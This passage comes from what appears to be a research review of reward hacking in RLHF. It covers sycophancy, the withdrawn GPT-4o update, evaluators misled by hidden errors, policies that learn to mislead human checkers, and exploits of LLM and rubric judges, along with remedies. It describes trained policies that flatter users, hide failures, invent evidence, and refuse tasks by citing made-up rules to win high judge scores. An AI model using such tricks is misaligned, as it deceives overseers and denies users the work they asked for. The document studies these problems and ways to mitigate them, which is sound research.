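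Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances of winning. No single feature changed those chances by more than about 6 percentage points, but the flattery example above assumed an advantage of only 7 points.

The effect on trained models was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But best-of-n with the same judge made a different model less likely to repeat such mistakes or to adopt a user's wrong answer. Both results are possible if agreeable answers sometimes score higher overall and sometimes lower, as in the formula above. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the earlier evidence mostly observational because it rarely separates the effect of the learned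 reward from that of the optimisation algorithm.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 common misconceptions and generated answers that endorsed them, using a preference model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 candidates. The Claude 2 judge preferred these answers to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the judge usually preferred it, but still chose the falsehood for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

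The crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want them confirmed. They could not look anything up, and some evidently found the false answer convincing.

### Later measurements of sycophancy

Agreeing with a user is reasonable when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model assess both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie.

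Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How strongly labels reward flattery therefore depends on the annotators and their task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even when annotators are right to prefer agreement, a judge trained on their labels may learn to reward agreement in general.

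Preference training may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

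This is good evidence that removing sycophancy from preference labels alone would not be enough. The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning against a reward model, since all three families used DPO or a similar direct method. The example answers could also reflect human preferences indirectly if they came from preference-trained models.

Users often like sycophantic models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.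 *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that users felt less respected by an AI with an "objective" persona than by an ordinary one.

These users were judging answers to their own questions, unlike the annotators who had not written InstructGPT's prompts. Users know better than annotators what they meant to ask, but they also have more to gain from hearing that they are right.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

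In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

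A small change in reward weights can make a model more flattering. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary reward and gains 2 on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total and the primary reward makes up the rest, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, so further optimisation makes flattery more common.

OpenAI's checks before release depended partly on the same kind of approval. Users in small trials seemed to like the new model, and automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too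 much on short-term feedback.

The case shows that rewards based on human approval can go wrong in a major product, but we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and named several changes that may have played a part, including better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

### Outcomes the evaluator cannot see

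Even a careful expert with plenty of time can misjudge an AI's work if part of it is out of view. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it.

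Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Let G(s) be the true value of what happened, s, and let o be the part the evaluator observes. The evaluator does not know s, but has a belief B(s′|o) about how likely each possible course of events s′ is, given o. The evaluator's estimate is then

believed value of o = Σ over s′ of B(s′|o) · G(s′)

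If the evaluator compares observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with unlimited data learns exactly how good the evaluator believes each outcome was, up to an additive constant. Training against that reward model therefore maximises the evaluator's belief about how good the outcome was.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. An agent that leaves errors visible can fix some of them and succeeds 60% of the time, and the evaluator can tell when it has failed. An agent that hides errors succeeds only 50% of the time, but its log looks the same whether it succeeds or fails. If the evaluator believes that such a log means success 80% of the time, the agent that hides errors gets an average score of 0.8 and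 the one that shows them gets 0.6, even though hiding errors leads to fewer successful installations.

The general result separates the evaluator's errors into two kinds:

average believed value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

In the example, the evaluator overrates each hidden failure by 0.8 and underrates each success by 0.2. Each happens half the time, so on average the evaluator overrates by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which matches the gap between 0.8 and 0.5.

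Moving from the policy with the highest true value to the one with the highest believed value raises believed value and lowers true value, unless one policy is best on both measures. The left-hand side therefore grows, so the evaluator must overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure "deceptive inflation". The second, "overjustification", occurs when a policy sacrifices real value to make its good work visible, for example by spending so long on detailed logs that it gets less done. Neither failure requires the policy to intend to deceive.

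A better-informed evaluator can remove the incentive to hide errors. If the evaluator in the example knew that a clean log meant success only half the time, hiding errors would earn 0.5 and the policy would do better by showing them. But the evaluator would have to update its beliefs as the policy changed.

Lang and Forré propose modelling an evaluator's beliefs and using them to interpret the feedback. If the developer knows that the evaluator thought the robot hand was holding the ball, the approval is evidence that holding the ball is good, and training can reward actual grasping. Their theoretical results show that a developer can recover the evaluator's values if the evaluator's beliefs cover enough combinations of the features that matter. Nobody can write down a person's beliefs in such detail, so Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pre-trained models to approximate them.

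### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to delay feedback until evaluators know what happened. Someone who has just received shopping advice can only guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences before asking for feedback. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

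They tested this in a simulated shop. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

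A large language model simulated the customer and supplied the preference labels. When the simulated customer gave feedback immediately after the conversation, training raised its satisfaction, but the true value of its purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim products had features they lacked. When the simulated customer found out whether the product met its requirement before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value both rose.

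The team then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so collecting more ratings at that point would not have shown which was better. This result is the strongest part of the evidence because real people gave the ratings, even though a model produced the training labels.

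Hindsight is easy to apply in the shop example because one fact determines whether a purchase was good. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulation could miss the consequences that matter most. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex, multi-stage processes.

### Do policies learn to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct test, in which people checked answers a model gave before and after RLHF. The test used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

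For the questions, the team trained policies with PPO against two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on human judgements of arguments in this kind of task. For the programs, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the team rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

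The team then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the full story and three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
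|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers people approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate | 41% → 48% | 43% → 59% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 47% → 70% | 41% → 65% | 30% → 48% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last row uses only cases the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so changes in which questions it answered correctly don't affect the comparison. Evaluators spent as much time on the answers produced after RLHF as on the earlier ones, and slightly more on the programs. After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

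Wen and colleagues concluded that standard RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports serious flaws in the training code for the question-answering task.

The code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. With little chance of learning to be correct, the policy could improve its score mainly by becoming more persuasive. When the reviewers reran the original training, their policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98%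 of questions.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the judge the full story. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment.

In a further run, the reviewers again cut the stories for the policy and withheld them from the judge, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original set-up. The reviewers do not count this as reward hacking, though by a broader definition a rising reward with no gain in accuracy still qualifies. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or the lack of prior reasoning also contributed.

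The reviewers did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured whether the policy trained with the full story would mislead people. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment. They found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. This flaw is less severe than a judge without the story, but it could be another reason people found the programs hard to check.

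Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has happened in real products trained on user ratings and think it is a plausible risk for future models. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF with paid annotators has this effect, and that it probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

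The original human measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training. They are best read as evidence of what can happen when a judge lacks the information to check an answer, which is close to the situation that Lang and colleagues analyse. Researchers would need to repeat the human study with the corrected training to learn whether the same thing happens when the judge has that information.

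## Exploiting language-model judges

An LLM judge can read more than a paid evaluator and doesn't tire, but a policy can exploit its mistakes too. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a reward based on an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots. Some of these blind spots lead to mistakes that no person would make.

### From a verdict to a reward

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, is the most detailed experiment on this problem. It uses two ways of turning a judge's verdict into a reward. In most runs, the judge gives each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9, and the reward is the expected score:

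reward = Σ over x of x · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the judge assigns to score x. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4. Two responses that would both have scored 7 can therefore earn different rewards, which avoids many ties.

In other runs, the judge compares the responses in a group two at a time, and each response earns its win rate:

reward = (number of other responses it beats) / (group size − 1)

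A response that beats five of the seven others in its group earns 0.71. The extra comparisons made training take about six times as long as it did with scores.

A non-reasoning judge gives its verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge first writes out an analysis. Developers can also give either kind a rubric.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

The Meta and Yale team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. Its scores supplied about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, a step known as distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold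 judge's:

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

The team used these judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

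Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also received nearly the maximum score from their own judge, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores eventually fell, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The judges' accuracy before training would not have predicted these results. The team measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement:

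| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled from medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, weaker on average |
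| 8B, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but only training against the smaller judge produced policies whose gold scores kept rising. Three judges with an agreement of about 86 led to three different outcomes. The test examples came from the same dataset as the judges' training data, so they did not include the unusual answers that the policies later learned to write.

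The table also shows that, without distillation, the reasoning judges failed by this measure in the same way as the non-reasoning judges. Long reasoning mattered too, as the most successful 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before its verdict, compared with 200 for the medium version and 43 for the short one. Rubrics written by the gold judge made the non-reasoning judge more accurate but did not stop the hacking. A KL penalty did not stop it either, at any of the four strengths the team tried with the Llama policy and the largest non-reasoning judge.

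### A gold judge that can be fooled

The team then read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In the 100 examples they checked, the policy consistently refused the user's request, cited a rule it had made up, and added praise for the refusal, presented as an independent assessment. In one example, the user asked for a short essay on personal habits. The gold judge treated the made-up rule as real, found nothing manipulative and was ready to award a 9, although an annotator would have noticed at once that there was no essay.

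The judge's instructions already required a very low score for any answer designed to manipulate it. The team rewrote the instructions several times, eventually targeting this specific trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the time. Of the 28 public models compared, only OpenAI's o3 did better, at 92.4%. A Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times the policy's size, won 36.4%. The policy scored lower, at 39.1%, on the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics.

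A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part and 86.2% on the harder prompts. One of its tricks was to add requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's own and mark down the other model's answer for not meeting them.

These results are less general than the scores suggest. The Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, and GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that judges from other companies lack. But the policy never trained against GPT-4.1, which was used on different prompts and compared answers instead of scoring them. So an independent benchmark is a weaker safeguard than it seems if its judge is also a language model.

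A fall in gold reward shows that a policy has found answers that its own judge scores highly and the gold judge does not. A rise could mean that the answers are better, or that the policy has found a weakness the two judges share. Distillation makes a shared weakness more likely, because the smaller judge is trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and may learn to accept the same bad arguments. The team concludes instead that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. Its experiment can't show whether the answers improved or the policy exploited a shared weakness, because the gold judge supplied both the reasoning that the smaller judge learned from and the final scores.

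### When direct answers train better policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps generating pairs of responses and the judge picks the better one. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

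Reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's choices better than judges that answered directly, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the direct-answer judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Their average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. An earlier version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

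Differences in judge training and in the gold judges help reconcile the two studies. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges without distillation, and reasoning judges trained without it also failed in the Meta and Yale experiment. Their gold judge answered directly, while the Meta and Yale gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned first. In both studies, the gold judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained against judges that answered the same way it did. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their direct judges may share preferences with the gold judge, but they did not test this.

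Their other checks give little evidence that the higher-rated stories were better written. In one of the settings where the direct judge won, 94% of its policy's best-rated stories began with the same line. When the team used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare the stories, it favoured the policies trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show whether their stories were better.

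### Rewards based on rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones, which should be harder to get wrong. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), policies trained on medical and scientific questions did better when the judge scored answers using a rubric for each question than when it rated them without one. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found that training with human-written rubrics beat training with plain judge scores on every benchmark tested.

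Human-written rubrics also seem to be better than model-written ones. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites an accuracy gap of about 27 percentage points between the two with the same judge. But writing rubrics by hand is slow, so many training sets use model-written ones.

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. A policy can raise this reward without improving its answers, either by getting the judge to credit criteria the answers don't meet or by meeting criteria that aren't enough to make an answer good.

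In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in each field.

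To measure how far the policy was exploiting its judge, the team looked at criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, the panel considered most of the credit the policy was learning to earn undeserved. With gpt-oss-120b, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or made a related but different point.

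A better judge did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the panel rated them lower for accuracy, relevance and especially conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In their data, 90% of the rubric weight went to content that should be present and only 9% to errors or faults that should be absent. A rubric writer can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but can't list every way in which an answer might mislead.

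They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward gave no such warning and kept rising almost to the end.

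### How adding up criteria hides a bad answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to the way developers combine criteria. Suppose a rubric has one vital criterion worth 5 points, such as telling a parent to seek urgent care, and five minor ones worth 2 points each. An answer that omits the vital advice but covers all the minor points earns 10 of 15, while one that gives the vital advice and two closely related minor points earns 9. A policy can therefore make up for failing the most important criterion by meeting easier, minor ones.

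The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the vital criterion and its two related details form one group and the other three criteria form another, the first answer scores 6 points and the second, better answer scores 9.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the ordinary weighted sum. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Training with the same criteria grouped, but not reworded, recovered about a third of that loss. The full method, which also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the training kind. Both scores are better than the weighted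 sum's, but the score on the doctors' criteria is still far below the untrained model's.

The trained policy's answers were four times as long as the original model's, but length was not the main cause, since shortening them by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged. In a direct test of the reward, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

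A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether answers met the doctors' criteria. LLM judges can disagree sharply about which of two answers is better. On scientific questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained policy's in 1% of pairs, while a GPT-5.6 model preferred them in 90%. On medical questions, both judges preferred the untrained model's answers, which makes that result more credible. On writing tasks, both strongly preferred the trained policy's answers, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

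Another approach is to make rubrics harder for the model to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. It narrowed the gap between the training judge and a stronger gold judge, and raised the gold judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

Developers can also supplement the rubric with other measures. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined a rubric score with an overall quality score and, where possible, automatic checks of requirements such as length. All four models trained this way improved on all five benchmarks of instruction-following and open-ended writing, with average gains of 4.7 to 8.7 points.

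### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own. They rewarded Qwen3-4B with the score from an ordinary rubric judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. They could then track the score without the bonus throughout training.

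The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, and did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for favoured words at about step 116. These words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training. It began exploiting the bonus for self-praise, which was much more common in unsuccessful answers, at about step 478. This suggests that the biases a policy exploits first will often be the hardest to notice, because they accompany real improvement.

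General benchmarks did not reliably reveal the damage. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores for some of the habits the policy had learned.

### Checks with people

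All of these studies relied mainly on language models to measure quality. In two other studies, people compared the results of rubric-based training, and the findings were more favourable.

The larger check is in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The team at Meta trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, using goals and rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. The judge was only a frozen copy of the starting model, but it could see the rubric, while the model being trained could not. In a 225-hour evaluation, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria.

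Two features of the design may have helped. The judge credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, on problems such as vagueness and overlooked flaws. The team also set a strict length limit, because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. Both measures address weaknesses that Mahmoud and colleagues later found in ordinary rubrics. However, the experts judged the plans without carrying them out, so they could have missed flaws that only an experiment would reveal.

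*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a similar check for an agent that writes research reports. Three people compared each of 30 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them, and preferred the new agent's reports on all three qualities they assessed. The new agent's lead was clearest on factual support, which its rubrics were designed to improve. But the rival agent had also trained with rubrics, so the comparison is better evidence for *DEEPRUBRIC*'s way of writing rubrics than for rubric training in general.

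## Limiting optimisation against a fixed judge

A developer who knows that a judge has flaws but can't collect new labels can still limit the damage by stopping training earlier, combining several judges, keeping the policy close to responses like those the judge was trained on, or building the judge differently. None of these methods changes the annotators' original choices.

### Choosing where to stop

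The simplest remedy is to optimise less, either with a stronger KL penalty or by ending training sooner. The two had much the same effect in experiments by Gao and colleagues. The judge's score can't show where to stop because it keeps rising, so the developer needs a second source of judgements.

One way to limit optimisation is to save copies of the policy at several distances from the reference policy, have annotators compare each copy's answers with the reference policy's on new prompts, and choose the copy with the highest win rate. With 500 comparisons per copy, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Quality often changes little near its peak, so mistakenly choosing a neighbouring copy makes little difference. But picking the highest of several noisy win rates favours copies that scored well by chance, as best-of-n does. If six copies were equally good, the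 highest win rate would be 2.8 points too high on average. A fresh round of comparisons on the chosen copy gives an unbiased estimate.

Testing a policy with a held-out judge is cheaper than testing it with held-out people. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test in which one judge drove the training and a second, trained on a separate part of the labels, measured the result. Both judges' scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both judges came from models with the same pre-training data, so they could share mistakes, and the gap between their scores may understate the over-optimisation.

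Their experiments support this. They evaluated policies with a large T5 model trained on the same preference data as the judges, and again with Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. Further training lowered the win rate in more cases when PaLM 2 was the evaluator, so a developer who relied on the T5 evaluator would have stopped training too late.

It is also possible to estimate the curve before training anything. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that samples from the reference policy are enough to predict the exponentially tilted policy's quality at any KL coefficient β:

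predicted quality = Σ quality(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Σ exp(r(y)/β)

The sums run over the sampled responses. If people rate one batch of these for quality, the developer can estimate results for many values of β and compare different judges without training a policy for each. With automatic scores, the team's estimates usually stabilised within 1,000 samples per prompt, but more slowly when β was small.

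The method is weakest at small values of β, where over-optimisation occurs and the developer needs it most. In Gans's example with three responses, the hack makes up 2% of the reference policy's output. A batch of 1,000 ratings would include about 20 hacks, and at β = 0.005 those 20 would carry 69% of the weight. If the hack occurred once in 100,000 answers, the batch would probably contain none, in which case the predicted curve would never turn down.

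### Why a KL limit does not carry over

A developer can't find a safe KL divergence for one training method and assume it is safe for another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward any method could reach at each divergence, for a model that summarises Reddit posts and another trained to answer safely. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. The same divergence presumably also exposes the policy to different amounts of the judge's error under each method. The researchers measured only the judge's score, so their results don't show which method gives the best true quality.

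Researchers also calculate the divergence in different ways. For PPO, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues) averages half the square of log(π/π₀), because the plain average of the log-ratio is noisy and can come out negative. The two methods give similar values only when the policy has changed little. If every response the policy gives has become 20 times as likely, the true divergence is 3.0 nats and the squared formula gives 4.5. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-ratio over tokens, so 20 nats spread over a 200-token answer would appear as 0.1.

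A KL penalty does not account for the judge's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it keeps the policy close to the reference policy, but annotators have often compared responses from other models. The penalty also discourages large changes that the judge correctly rewards. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, even a strict KL limit may not help.

When Coste and colleagues trained against a single judge with a KL penalty as the only protection, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent a decline in gold reward, and this penalty considerably lowered the final gold reward. With an ensemble of judges, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough.

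### Combining several judges

An ensemble is a group of judges that score the same response. If their mistakes differ, a response that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine k scores:

mean = (1/k) · Σ rᵢ

worst case = the lowest rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ · variance of the rᵢ

The coefficient λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The table applies the rules to four invented responses, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for the team's best-of-n tests:

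| Response | Scores from five judges | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Excellent, but one judge underrates it | 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| Bad, but one judge overrates it | 5.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Bad, but all judges overrate it | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

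The mean ranks the third response above the decent one because a single judge's mistake outweighs the other four judges' scores. The worst-case rule avoids this, but it also ranks the excellent response below the decent one. The uncertainty-weighted rule ranks the first three in the right order. All three rules rank the fourth response first.

Scores from different judges need a common zero point before they can be compared. Otherwise one judge's scores might all be 3 points higher than another's for no reason, and the higher judge would never supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty to the judge's training loss, proportional to (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pulls each pair's average score towards zero.

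Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design with small open models. A 7-billion-parameter judge, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate the rate at which annotators disagree. They trained five proxy judges on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changes the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

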